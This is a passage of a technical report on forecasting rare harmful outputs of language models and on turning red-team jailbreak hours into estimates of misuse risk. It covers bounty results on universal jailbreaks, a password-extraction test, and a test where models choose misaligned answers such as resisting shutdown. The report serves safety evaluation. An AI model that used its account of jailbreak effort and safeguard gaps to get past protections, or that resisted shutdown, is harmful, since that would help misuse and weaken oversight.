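The measures can differ greatly. If 10,000 queries each have a probability of 0.0001, the worst-query risk is 0.0001 and no query passes the 0.5 threshold, but the aggregate risk is 63%.

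Forecasting any of them requires estimating Q(n), the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches, for an n much larger than the number of test queries.

### Fitting the line

Elicitation probabilities are hard to extrapolate directly because they span many powers of ten and can't exceed 1. Jones and colleagues convert each one to a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

using natural logarithms. A probability of 0.001 has a score of −1.93, and a probability of 0.5 has a score of 0.37. The score grows without limit as p approaches 1, so every forecast score converts back to a valid probability.

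Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. The method assumes that, among the highest scores,

log S(ψ) = aψ + b,

where a is negative because fewer queries reach higher scores.

The assumption comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. For a wide range of distributions, the maximum of many independent draws tends towards one of three shapes. One of these, the Gumbel distribution, has

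S(x) = 1 − exp(−e^(−(x−μ)/β)).

When x is large, the inner exponential is tiny, and 1 − exp(−ε) is close to ε when ε is tiny. Taking logarithms gives

log S(x) ≈ −x/β + μ/β,

which is a straight line with slope −1/β. Jones and colleagues do not prove that elicitation scores behave this way. They argue by analogy with training, where a model's average error on new text falls predictably as training increases, and suggest that searching through more queries works like more training. They then test whether the forecasts are accurate.

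To find a and b, they fit a line to the ten highest test scores by least squares. To forecast the score that one query in n exceeds, set S to 1/n:

−log n = aψ + b, so ψ = −(log n + b)/a.

The formula that Jones and colleagues printed has log n − b in place of log n + b, which does not follow from the line before it. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, give the correct sign. Converting the score back to a probability gives

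−log Q(n) = e^(b/a) · n^(1/a).

Since a is negative, −log Q(n) shrinks by the same factor every time n grows tenfold.

### A worked example

Suppose the riskiest query has an elicitation probability of 0.001 in a test of 100 queries and 0.01 in a test of 1,000. Then −log p has fallen from 6.91 to 4.61, or by a third. If it keeps falling by a third with each tenfold increase, the forecasts are:

| Number of queries | −log p | Worst-query risk |
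|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.91 | 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 4.61 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 3.07 | 0.05 |
| 100,000 | 2.05 | 0.13 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.36 | 0.26 |

Here a is about −5.7 and b is about −15.6. The sign of b matters because the printed formula would give 0.99 for 10,000 queries instead of 0.05.

The same line gives the other two measures. A query with a failure probability above 0.5 would occur about once in 47 million queries. In a deployment of 10,000 queries, the 100 riskiest would together have about a 36% chance of causing at least one failure, although the riskiest one fails 5% of the time.

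Small differences in the test can change a long-range forecast a lot. If the riskiest of the 1,000 queries had a probability of 0.005, the forecast for a million queries would be 0.09. If that probability were 0.02, the forecast would be 0.49. Fitting the line to ten scores instead of two makes it steadier, but Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their forecasts are still sensitive to which queries are in the test.

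### How accurate the forecasts were

The original experiments used models from 2024, mainly Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, all meant to extract harmful information. Jones and colleagues fitted their line on 100 to 1,000 of these queries and used it to forecast the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

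Estimating so many probabilities by repeated sampling would have taken too much compute. For most experiments, the researchers instead calculated the probability that the model would write one particular harmful sentence, which takes a single pass through the model. This calculation excludes answers that give the same information in different words.

The forecasts of worst-query risk were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of fitting a line to the highest ones, was too low 72% of the time. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they give developers false confidence.

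The line was also more accurate on average. These are the mean errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten:

| Measure | Line through the highest scores | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 powers of ten means that some forecasts were very wrong. Even if every forecast in the accurate 72% missed by a factor of ten, the other 28% must have missed by about 3.5 powers of ten on average, or a factor of about 3,000. In most of these large misses, the predicted and actual probabilities were probably both tiny, since the average absolute error was below 0.02.

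In a smaller but more direct experiment, Jones and colleagues took 100 or 500 actual responses per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether each contained a key piece of harmful information. They then forecast how often the riskiest of up to 10,000 queries would produce such a response. The forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.5, compared with about 3 for the assumption that no query in deployment would be riskier than the riskiest one in the test.

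They also tested sincere use, with 100,000 system prompts (the standing instructions that a business gives a model) that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote for assistants in fields such as medicine and sales. They forecast how likely the worst of these prompts was to make the model choose a misaligned answer to a multiple-choice question, such as resisting a shutdown. The forecasts were off by only about 15% on average, but a model's choice between two written options may not reflect what it would do in open-ended work.

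Red teams could use the forecasts to decide how to allocate their computing power. Jones and colleagues used them to predict whether a red team with a fixed amount of computing power would find a riskier query by generating many queries with a model that needs little computing power per query or fewer with a model that needs more. Using the forecasts, they picked the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that won more often. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

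### Cheaper ways to measure elicitation probability

Repeated sampling takes a lot of compute, but taking one response per query can badly understate the risk. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave small open models 313 undisguised harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely next word. When it answered each request 10,000 times with normal randomness, it complied at least once with 74% of them.

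They reduced the cost with importance sampling, which makes rare events common and then corrects for having done so. They altered the model's internal activity to produce an unsafe version, sampled k responses from that, and calculated

p ≈ (1/k) Σ h(xᵢ) · P(xᵢ)/U(xᵢ),

where h is 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise, P is the original model's probability of writing the response, and U is the unsafe version's. Suppose 100 of 500 responses are harmful, and the original model is 2,000 times less likely to write each of them. The estimate is 100/500 × 1/2,000, or 0.0001. Ordinary sampling would need about 10,000 responses to see one such failure on average. In the experiments, importance sampling matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses.

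Angell and colleagues then used their estimates to predict the worst-query risk among unseen queries. The predictions were accurate, but the task was easy because the unseen set was only 2.3 times as large as the test set, and the random split probably put rewordings of the same requests in both.

Other methods don't need an unsafe version of the model. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes one that starts from a complete response and repeatedly tries small edits, accepting only some of them. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) generate many responses in parallel and pause at intervals to sort the unfinished ones into groups. They copy responses in rare, promising groups and drop some from common ones, adjusting the responses' weights so that each group's total probability stays the same.

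For one category of harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, the true rate was about 0.25%. With 1,024 samples, this method estimated 0.31%, while the importance sampling of Angell and colleagues estimated 0.57%. In a test on toxic stories, the method had a modest advantage over ordinary sampling, and its best version needed about half as many samples.

The samples also remain useful if a developer later widens its definition of harm. Liu and colleagues lowered the threshold for calling a story toxic and reused their old samples. For the widest definition, most versions of their method gave estimates within about 2% of the true rate. Importance sampling gave an estimate 58% too low because its unsafe model had concentrated on the original kind of harm. A developer could therefore reuse an old test when usage analysis reveals a problem that nobody had defined.

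All these methods were tested on small models. Importance sampling as Angell and colleagues use it also requires access to the model's weights, which developers have but most outside testers of commercial models do not.

### When the highest scores mislead

Even perfect measurements of elicitation probability don't guarantee a good forecast. In the original misuse experiments, the same model generated both the test and deployment queries for each substance from the same instruction. The two sets therefore shared a distribution, and the queries were probably much more alike than those of real users.

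Schwarzer and Niekum tested the method on more varied prompts, taken from those marked as toxic in WildChat. They measured the probability that a model's response would begin with an offensive word, then used a small set of prompts to forecast the highest probability in a large set. The forecasts were too low for all 11 models. In one case, which they chose to illustrate a large error, they tested 250 prompts, and the forecast for 2,050 was too low by a factor of about 60.

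Both sets were random samples from the same pool, so a shared distribution was not enough. Schwarzer and Niekum divide the error in the forecast score into three main parts:

forecast − actual ≈ T + C − G.

T is chance variation in the highest scores, which usually makes the forecast slightly too high when the line is fitted to ten scores. C is the error from extending a straight line when the true relationship curves, and it can make the forecast too high or too low. G is the error that arises when the deployment contains a rare, risky kind of query that the test lacks, and it always makes the forecast too low.

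Suppose one query in 20,000 uses an unusual and effective way of asking for dangerous advice. A random test of 1,000 queries has a 95% chance of containing no such queries, while a deployment of a million queries would contain about 50. If the test misses them, the line will describe only the ordinary queries, however well it fits.

The error grows if the test prompts differ from the deployment prompts. In another experiment, Schwarzer and Niekum gave a model a secret password and sent it prompts designed to extract the password. The squared error rose from 3.1 to 13.8 when they drew the test prompts from only the mildest kind of attack and the deployment prompts from the other kinds.

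They propose changing the model instead of the forecasting method. They fine-tuned models so that the highest risks in a large set of queries followed the line fitted to a small set, which reduced the squared error by a factor of about 60 in the password experiment. However, this training can make a model more predictable without making it safer. When they trained without their usual safeguard and kept the same split between test and deployment prompts throughout, the forecasts improved, but the highest probability of leaking the password rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The training also requires risk scores for deployment-sized sets of queries, so a developer must already have many realistic queries.

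### Searching for rare queries

Importance sampling can also target risky queries instead of risky responses. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, tested models on school mathematics problems whose names and numbers could be changed. On one problem, 82% of the errors by the open model gpt-oss-20b involved the fraction 2/7. The researchers learned which values caused errors, tested those more often, and corrected for the oversampling. They could then estimate the error rate with up to 156 times fewer responses than uniform sampling required.

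The correction works because every version of a problem is equally likely by construction, but nobody can specify the corresponding probability for a real user's message.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by defining their own distribution of prompts. They turn random numbers into strings of words and word fragments, send these to a model, keep the most extreme cases and search for similar ones. If each round keeps the top tenth, and a fifth of the cases count as severe after three rounds, the estimated probability is 0.1³ × 0.2, or 0.0002. They used as few as 200 queries to estimate how often models produce extremely long answers. The models they tested included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Because real users don't write such prompts, Eshra and colleagues warn against treating the results as rates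 in deployment.

The search can give misleading results for very rare outputs. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) studied outputs with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion in very small models. Importance sampling over queries often found no examples and returned an estimate of zero. An existing method that uses the model's internal activity avoided this problem but tended to overestimate. They developed a less biased method, but the existing one scored better when they penalised underestimates heavily. A safety team may reasonably prefer a forecast that is usually too high, provided it knows about the bias.

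### What usage data could repair

Usage data could supply the realistic queries that these methods lack. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) defines reliability as the chance of completing n tasks without failure when the tasks follow the model's "operational profile", which is how likely each task is in practice. A developer could approximate this profile by replaying real prefixes, as Williams and colleagues do, and could estimate each prefix's elicitation probability by sampling many responses instead of one.

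The exact wording of those prefixes matters. Angell and colleagues had another model reword harmful requests without trying to make them more effective. For Llama-3.1-8B, one request had an estimated probability of 1.4 in 10 million as first written and 1.4 in 1,000 in the riskiest of 25 rewordings. The cluster descriptions that companies publish don't preserve these differences in wording, so an outsider who wrote test queries from them could misestimate the probability by a factor of thousands.

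Usage data could also reduce how far a developer has to extrapolate. Forecasting failures across a billion queries from a test of 1,000 random ones requires extrapolating a millionfold. If the developer knows that one query in 20,000 is of a particular risky kind, it can expect 50,000 of that kind in the billion. It could collect 500 of them from its logs, fit a separate line to them, and extrapolate only a hundredfold, which is within the range that Jones and colleagues tested. This would also prevent the underestimate that results when a random test misses the risky kind entirely.

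After release, the developer could keep measuring the highest elicitation probabilities in new traffic. Jones and colleagues suggest doing this to estimate how much longer a deployment can continue at low risk. The developer would also be able to detect changes in how people use the model, which it cannot do from the predecessor's logs.

But a good match on common uses is weak evidence of a good match at the extremes. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions can be almost identical by standard measures and still have very different worst cases in a large enough deployment. A developer can't fit a separate line for a kind of query that its usage analysis has never identified, and privacy thresholds hide many of the rarest kinds.

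The forecasts of aggregate risk also assume one response per query, while real users can resend a prompt. A query with an elicitation probability of 0.01 has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) gives a formula for this kind of persistence. If the chance of success per attempt follows a Beta distribution across harmful queries, the share that still fail after N attempts is roughly

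C · N^(−α),

where C and α depend on the distribution. With α = 0.5, making 100 times as many attempts reduces that share by a factor of ten. Logs could show how often people resend a prompt, which would tell testers what N to use.

Attackers who adapt their prompts to the model's answers are harder to forecast, because each query depends on earlier answers. Jones and colleagues assume attackers do not adapt this way. Logs of attacks on an older model show what worked against that model, but a skilled attacker facing a new one will look for other attacks.

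## Turning red-team hours into an estimate of misuse risk

The effort of attackers who adapt is easier to measure in hours, the unit developers often use to report red-team work. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) describes how a developer could convert red-team hours into an estimate of the harm people would do with a model each year. Its example is an assistant that could help someone cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards, so the developer has to argue that the safeguards keep the risk below a chosen threshold.

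The argument covers only "novices", defined as people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. An attempt counts only if the person works on it for more than two weeks.

### Measuring the cost of evasion

Experts on the threat first write a set of harmful requests that covers each stage of causing the harm. Red teamers then try to get the protected assistant to give useful answers to these requests. The developer grades each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means as helpful as the answer the same model would give without safeguards. For each red teamer, the developer plots the hours spent against the number of requests fulfilled. Clymer and colleagues call this plot the safeguard evasion cost curve.

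The curve's shape matters as well as its height. One red teamer might get an answer every three days. Another might get nothing for weeks, then find a universal jailbreak (a method that works on nearly any request) and finish the list in an afternoon.

Account bans need a separate test, because red teamers who kept losing their accounts would spend little time looking for weaknesses. In the main test, the developer tells them when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty for each ban. A second red team measures how long it takes to regain access despite identity checks, and experts adjust the result for illegal methods the team can't use. If regaining access takes four days and a red teamer would have been banned three times, the developer adds 12 days.

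The test also has to account for the developer updating its safeguards. Clymer and colleagues assume that the developer retrains them every 24 hours on any jailbreaks it has discovered. A red teamer with a working jailbreak could get through the whole list of requests before the next retraining, while a real novice could use only about three answers a day. In the test, the developer therefore also retrains after every three fulfilled requests.

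### From hours to harm

The developer next needs two other curves. The time-cost curve, p(t), gives a novice's chance of success after spending time t on an attempt. The willingness-to-pay distribution, f(t), describes how long novices will persist before they stop. If there are a attempts a year and each success does damage D, the expected annual damage is

R = a · D · ∫ p(t) f(t) dt.

The developer calculates R for a world without the assistant and again for a world with the protected assistant. The difference is the uplift, the additional harm that the assistant causes.

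The red-team results determine p(t) for the protected assistant. Suppose a novice with an unprotected assistant would make Q useful requests per month, and that evading the safeguards for r requests takes an extra time E(r). Then

p_protected(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q).

The novice makes the same progress but takes longer, so more people give up before they succeed.

The paper's formula for the world without the assistant uses the unprotected assistant's success curve, which appears to be a slip. Taken literally, the formula would make safeguards of any strength appear to reduce risk below its level before the assistant existed.

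### An example with invented figures

Suppose that novices make 100 attempts a year at some crime, and that each success does $10 million of damage. With an unprotected assistant, a novice would make 20 useful requests a month. The red team needs three days of evasion per request, or about two months for 20 requests. Progress that would take one month with the unprotected assistant therefore takes three months with the protected one. Every figure here is invented:

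| Time invested | Share of attempts | Success without AI | Success with unprotected assistant | Success with protected assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 60% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 3 months | 30% | 0.5% | 5% | 1% |
| 12 months | 10% | 4% | 20% | 6% |
| Expected successes a year | | 0.55 | 4.1 | 0.9 |

Someone who works against the safeguards for three months makes as much progress as someone who works without them for one month, so the chance of success is 1%. Someone who works against them for a year makes four months' worth of progress, for which the invented chance of success is 6%. The uplift is 0.9 − 0.55 = 0.35 successes a year, or $3.5 million. Without safeguards, it would be $35.5 million a year. If the threshold is $5 million a year, the developer can release the assistant with its safeguards.

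That decision depends heavily on how long people persist. If 20% of novices last a year instead of 10%, and 50% stop after one month instead of 60%, the uplift rises to $5.5 million. This puts the assistant over the threshold, even though its safeguards and the red team's results have not changed.

The shape of the evasion curve can matter even more. Suppose the red team still takes two months to get its first 20 answers, but only because it needs that long to find a universal jailbreak. After that, it can get every answer without further effort to evade the safeguards. A novice with a year to spend would then have ten months of unrestricted help, and if that gives a 17% chance of success, the uplift is $14.5 million. A developer that reported only the average time for the first 20 requests would miss this fourfold difference.

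The equation can also go wrong when safeguards are very strong. If evasion took five extra months for every month of progress, someone with a year would get only two months' worth of help, and their calculated chance of success could fall below the 4% they would have without AI. The assistant would then appear to prevent crime. A real novice could stop using it, so the developer should not let the protected curve fall below the no-AI curve.

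### Tests, guesses and logs

Red-team hours are only one of the inputs, and experts have to estimate most of the others:

| Input | Main source in the safety case | What usage data could add |
|---|---|---|
| Time needed to evade safeguards | Red-team test | How long real users keep trying after refusals |
| Time lost to bans | Separate test and expert judgement | How often bans happen and how quickly people return |
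| Success with an unprotected assistant | Experts, using capability tests | Little |
| Useful requests per month | Experts, using capability tests | The pace and order of requests in past cases of misuse |
| Success without AI | Expert judgement | Nothing |
| Number of attempts | Expert judgement | How many accounts make relevant requests |
| Time people will invest | Expert judgement | How long those accounts stay active |
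| Damage per success | Expert judgement | Nothing |

Usage data could therefore help most in estimating how many people try and how long they persist. The estimates would still be incomplete, because a novice may spend most of a year in a workshop or use several companies' models, and one company's logs would show only a few conversations.

Experiments with people could replace some of the guesses about success. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that such experiments should be standard practice and should measure how much a model adds to what a user could already do with conventional tools. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes one such experiment, in which non-experts who used advanced models to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible one as people who had only the internet. But writing a feasible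 protocol is much easier than carrying it out, so the experiment covers only part of the path to harm.

Clymer and colleagues call their model a toy with highly uncertain parameters. They also acknowledge that some of its assumptions are false, such as that the number of attempts per year is fixed and that the assistant affects risk only by saving time. To compensate, they choose pessimistic values. But if a developer does this for every input, multiplying them together produces a risk estimate that is far too high, and Clymer and colleagues warn that evaluations which "cry wolf" would burden companies unnecessarily.

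### What the public counts of misuse measure

Companies publish some figures on real misuse, and the largest is Anthropic's count of banned accounts. Anthropic banned 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, *Platform Security*, 2025) and 690,000 in the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, *System Trust and Reporting*, 2025). It banned 1.45 million in the second half of 2025 (January 2026 edition) and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026 (July 2026 edition).

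The count that rose eightfold in six months covers much more than attacks, so the rise doesn't necessarily mean that attacks surged. It includes people who break Anthropic's terms of service or use Claude from unsupported countries. Business Today's *Anthropic may ask for your ID to use Claude* (2026) adds users under 18. The pages from 2025 mention only breaches of the usage policy as grounds for action, so Anthropic may also have widened what it counts. Growth in the number of users and better detection would raise the count too.

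Some of the bans were mistakes. In the first half of 2026, users filed 398,000 appeals and Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans, or about 11% of the number of appeals. In late 2024, the figure was about 4%. The true error rate is unknown because most banned users never appeal.

Accounts also don't correspond one-to-one with people. One operator can run thousands of automated accounts, as in the search-engine spam network that Anthropic found with Clio, and a banned user can open a new account and be banned again. The count leaves out everyone who evaded detection, the people a safety case most needs to include.

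The uplift model requires the number of people who spent more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. If they accounted for one ban in 100,000, there would have been 114 of them in those six months, or 11 if they accounted for one in a million. The published ban total is compatible with either number, and the estimated risk would differ by a factor of ten.

Anthropic publishes a separate count for one type of abuse. In the first half of 2026, it sent 15,079 reports of child sexual abuse material to NCMEC, the American clearinghouse for such reports. Most came from matching uploaded files against known images, so the count mainly measures what people upload, not how hard they try to get harmful output from the model. It still shows that a company can report misuse by category without exposing anyone's conversations.

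Threat reports describe fewer cases in more detail. PurpleSec's *AI Model Misuse* (2026), a security company's reference page, cites OpenAI's October 2025 report for a total of more than 40 networks disrupted since February 2024, or about two a month, including covert influence operations and cyber espionage. The figure is more than a year old and doesn't show how many people were in each network. It also leaves out lone offenders, the only people Clymer and colleagues' safety case covers.

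The counts of forty networks and 11.4 million accounts can't be combined into one measure of adversarial pressure, and neither includes how long anyone tried. Account counts for Anthropic's redacted clusters about evasion would come closer to such a measure if they also showed how long each account had been active.

### How hard red teams have tried

Published figures for red-team effort are more precise. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, invited 405 people to attack a version of Claude protected by classifiers that block dangerous questions and answers. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that worked on ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Nobody found one in an estimated 4,720 hours. The estimate has a 90% range of 3,242 to 7,417 hours because the researchers inferred it from usage logs and participants'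 own reports.

That system was a prototype that refused far too many harmless requests to be suitable for everyday use. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of four later systems, each with eight questions. A finding counted as high-risk if it produced answers at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's for more than five of the eight questions. A universal jailbreak had to do so for all eight.

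| System | Attempts | High-risk findings | Findings per 100,000 attempts | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 4 |
| Single new classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Two-stage system | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

The people who found the four universal jailbreaks against the previous generation estimated that they took an average of 27 hours each. The clean result from 2025 therefore did not hold for a later system of the same general design that refused fewer harmless requests. A developer should spend its red-team hours on the system it will release.

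The production version had the lowest rate of findings, but one finding is too few to establish much. If it had been no better than the previous generation, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 findings on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. If it had been no better than the two-stage system, the chance of one or none would have been nearly half.

Red teamers spent about 1,736 hours on the production version, and the one high-risk finding took 30 hours. By the 3/m rule, finding no universal jailbreak in that time is compatible with a rate of up to one per 580 hours. If the public spent 100,000 hours trying, that rate would produce about 170 universal jailbreaks. This calculation treats all hours as equal, but 17 people who each try for 100 hours are much more likely to find something that takes 30 hours of sustained work than 174 people who each try for ten. Reports of red-team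 effort would be more useful if they included how many hours each person spent.

The red-teamers' skill matters at least as much. Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort, as Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote. Anyone who relied on the bounty alone would have overestimated the safeguards.

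The UK AI Security Institute has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested. It compared two leading models released six months apart, and an expert needed 10 minutes to jailbreak the older one and more than seven hours to jailbreak the newer one. Both tests concerned biological misuse, which companies guard against most heavily. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by the head of the institute's red team, gives jailbreak times of five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. A single figure for "hours to break the model" would hide this thirtyfold difference.

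More recent results are in the same range. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the institute's team took about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot. But before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the American government, the institute and other outside testers spent thousands of hours testing it and its less restricted twin, Mythos 5, without finding a universal jailbreak, according to Quartz (2026). For Fable 5.1, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. This is a narrower claim, since critical is the top level of the company's draft scale and less severe jailbreaks could still exist.

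A developer may therefore learn more from seven hours of expert work than from a thousand hours by a mixed crowd. But the developer can't use either figure directly as a novice's evasion time in the uplift model. The institute expects a novice to need far longer than its own experts but doesn't say how much longer.

### Updating the estimate after release

An estimate made before release soon goes out of date, because after release far more people can look for weaknesses and share what they find. Clymer and colleagues propose three policies. First, the developer releases the assistant only if its estimated risk is below the threshold. Second, the red team keeps working throughout deployment, with permission to search the internet and buy jailbreaks on black markets as a criminal would. Third, if the estimate is on course to exceed the threshold, the developer has one month to repair the safeguards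 or restrict access.

The red team's curve then becomes what the UK AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes as a continuous signal of risk, which a bounty programme could also supply. In the invented example, if a red teamer found a free universal jailbreak on a public forum, the evasion time would fall to almost nothing, and the estimated uplift would rise from $3.5 million towards $35.5 million a year.

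Whether a month is fast enough depends on how long the crime takes. Clymer and colleagues simulated a sudden and complete failure of the safeguards. With their example settings, the annual risk took three months to cross the threshold because novices still needed time to finish their attempts. The developer has no such delay to rely on if a few answers are enough to cause serious harm within days, and Clymer and colleagues don't solve that case.

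Fable 5 is a real example of restricted access. The American government imposed export controls on it and Mythos 5 within days of their launch, forcing Anthropic to suspend both worldwide. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* reports that the government lifted the controls after 19 days and that the models returned with additional limits. A suspension within the one-month limit is therefore feasible, but it is less clear that a company would suspend a model based on its own risk estimate, since the government forced this suspension.

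Anthropic has since published a draft scale that rates jailbreaks affecting cybersecurity on four factors: how much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing abilities, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone could turn it into a working attack, and how easily they could obtain it. A jailbreak that is already public gets the top score for ease of obtaining it, while one that requires months of specialist work gets zero. That zero can become the top score as soon as the finder posts the jailbreak, so the time needed to discover it limits misuse only while the method stays private.

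Logs can help check whether anyone is using a reported jailbreak. After a researcher shared supposedly dangerous answers from Fable 5, Anthropic reviewed recent usage and found no evidence that people had got past its safeguards to produce truly dangerous content, according to SecurityWeek. Anthropic also concluded that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5. But, as with Clio, finding no evidence of successful attacks doesn't rule them out.

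### Attackers who are better than the red team

The main objection to this approach is that a few determined attackers matter more than the average one. The invented example supports this, since the 10% of novices who persist for a year account for about half of the successes with an unprotected assistant and two-thirds with the protected one. Casual attackers give up first when safeguards are added, so the remaining risk depends increasingly on a small group whose size and patience nobody has measured.

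Clymer and colleagues reply that the red team should be stronger than the people it represents. Their safety case requires red-team members to be more competent on average than novice attackers, with at least the same resources and information. The developer hires people with a record of evading safeguards, pays them bonuses for success, drops those who perform poorly, and excludes anyone who owns shares in the company. The red team can also attempt the easiest requests first, while a real criminal needs specific questions answered in a specific order.

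This reply is fairly convincing when the attacker is a novice working alone, but weaker when many people are searching, because a higher average doesn't guarantee a better best performer. Suppose skill follows a bell curve, and a red team of 20 is on average one standard deviation better than the public. Its best member will typically be about 2.9 standard deviations above the public average, while the best of 10,000 members of the public will be about 3.9 above it. Most of those 10,000 may be hobbyists with no wish to hurt anyone, but a novice can use whatever they post. Continuous red teaming helps if they post it openly or sell it where the red team can buy it, but not if they pass it privately to someone with worse intentions.

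A bigger problem is that the safety case covers only novices. It assumes that the assistant can raise the risk only by helping them, which is no longer true of some recent models. Anthropic judged in June 2026 that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. A red team that outmatches a lone amateur with $30,000 may not outmatch a criminal organisation or a foreign intelligence service, which could hire equally skilled people and keep them at work for years. To cover such groups, a developer would need a much stronger red team and a separate estimate of how long these attackers would persist. Ban counts would be little help with that estimate, because losing an account barely hinders a group that can afford new identities.

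## Could usage data set the amount of testing before release?

Red-team hours measure how hard a model is to attack, while usage studies and replayed conversations measure what people normally do with it. A developer that wanted to base its testing budget on evidence would have to combine them, because each covers only part of the pressure on a model:

| Source of evidence | Inputs | Personas | Attacks | Agent work | Left out | Rarest visible event |
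|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clio's first survey | Subjects, in clusters | Only if an analyst asks | Recurring patterns, without intent | None | Business customers | Depends on an unpublished minimum |
| ChatGPT and Claude usage counts | Shares by subject or task | Little beyond role-play | Little | Claude Code and some customers' tool calls | Mostly business customers | 15 in a million (first Economic Index) |
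| Disempowerment study by Sharma and colleagues | Mainly personal conversations | Vulnerable, deferential and attached users | Removed on purpose | None | Users with malicious intent | About 1 in 500,000, before rating errors |
| Outside pilot run by Anthropic | Chats and coding sessions | Users who push back | Goals, but not methods of evasion | Claude Code | Team, Enterprise and API customers | About 1 in 5,000 for clusters, if the minimum is 50 |
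| Deployment Simulation by Williams and colleagues | Recent real conversations | Whatever those contain | Some | Employees' coding sessions | Temporary chats, business and API customers, attachments | 1 in 200,000 messages, or 1 in 35,000 for new kinds of failure |
| WildChat replay by Sheahan and Carroll | Chats from 2023–24 | Whatever those contain | Some | Almost none | Everyone who did not volunteer | About 1 in 33,000 |
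| Rare-failure forecasts by Jones and colleagues | Queries written by a model | Business assistants | Requests for dangerous information | None | Real users | No fixed limit, because the method extrapolates |
| Red-team model by Clymer and colleagues | Harmful requests written by experts | Novice criminals | Adaptive attacks | Little | Ordinary users and well-funded groups | Depends on hours and skill |

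Almost every row leaves out API customers, whose software calls a model directly. This is a serious gap because many companies run their agents this way. The most detailed evidence on attacks comes from people whom developers pay to attack their models, so it contains little information about how often real users attempt attacks.

### Five steps from usage to a budget

A developer could combine this evidence as follows:

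1. Estimate the share of use that falls into each kind of context, meaning a combination of subject, user behaviour and tools.
2. Sample the risky contexts more heavily than their share of use.
3. Weight the results by the real shares to get a failure rate for deployment.
4. Set a separate budget for deliberate attacks.
5. Measure the shares and failure rates again after release, and correct the next budget.

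Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, propose a simple version of the third step. They take the share of test prompts in a category that a model fails to refuse, and multiply it by how common the category is in WildChat:

estimated rate = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence.

The paper's example uses Claude 3 Haiku, a 2024 model. It refused 84.8% of test prompts about sexual content, which made up 5.93% of WildChat queries, so the formula gives 0.152 × 0.0593, or about 0.9% of all queries. For violence and extremism, it gives about 0.15%. The paper instead prints 0.12% for sexual content and 1.15% for violence and extremism. These figures do not follow from the formula and reverse the order of the two categories, so a developer that relied on them would concentrate on the wrong one.

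The formula also assumes that a model fails as often on real queries as on test prompts about the same subject. This can be checked roughly for GPT-5.4 by multiplying its failure rates on OpenAI's difficult prompts by the WildChat prevalences. The rates below are per 100,000 responses:

| Behaviour | Difficult prompts × WildChat prevalence | Deployment Simulation | Real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 397 | 92 | 110 |
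| Hate | 8 | 25 | 39 |
| Self-harm | 0.7 | 5.5 | 3.7 |

The estimates from the reweighted prompts are too high by a factor of 3.6 for sexual content and too low by a factor of five or six for the other two categories. Some of this error comes from WildChat's age and from differences in how the two projects define the categories. But the estimates from the simulation, which replays real conversations, are within a factor of 1.6 for all three. So for the second step, a developer should draw real conversations from each risky context instead of writing difficult prompts about the same subject.

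### An illustrative example

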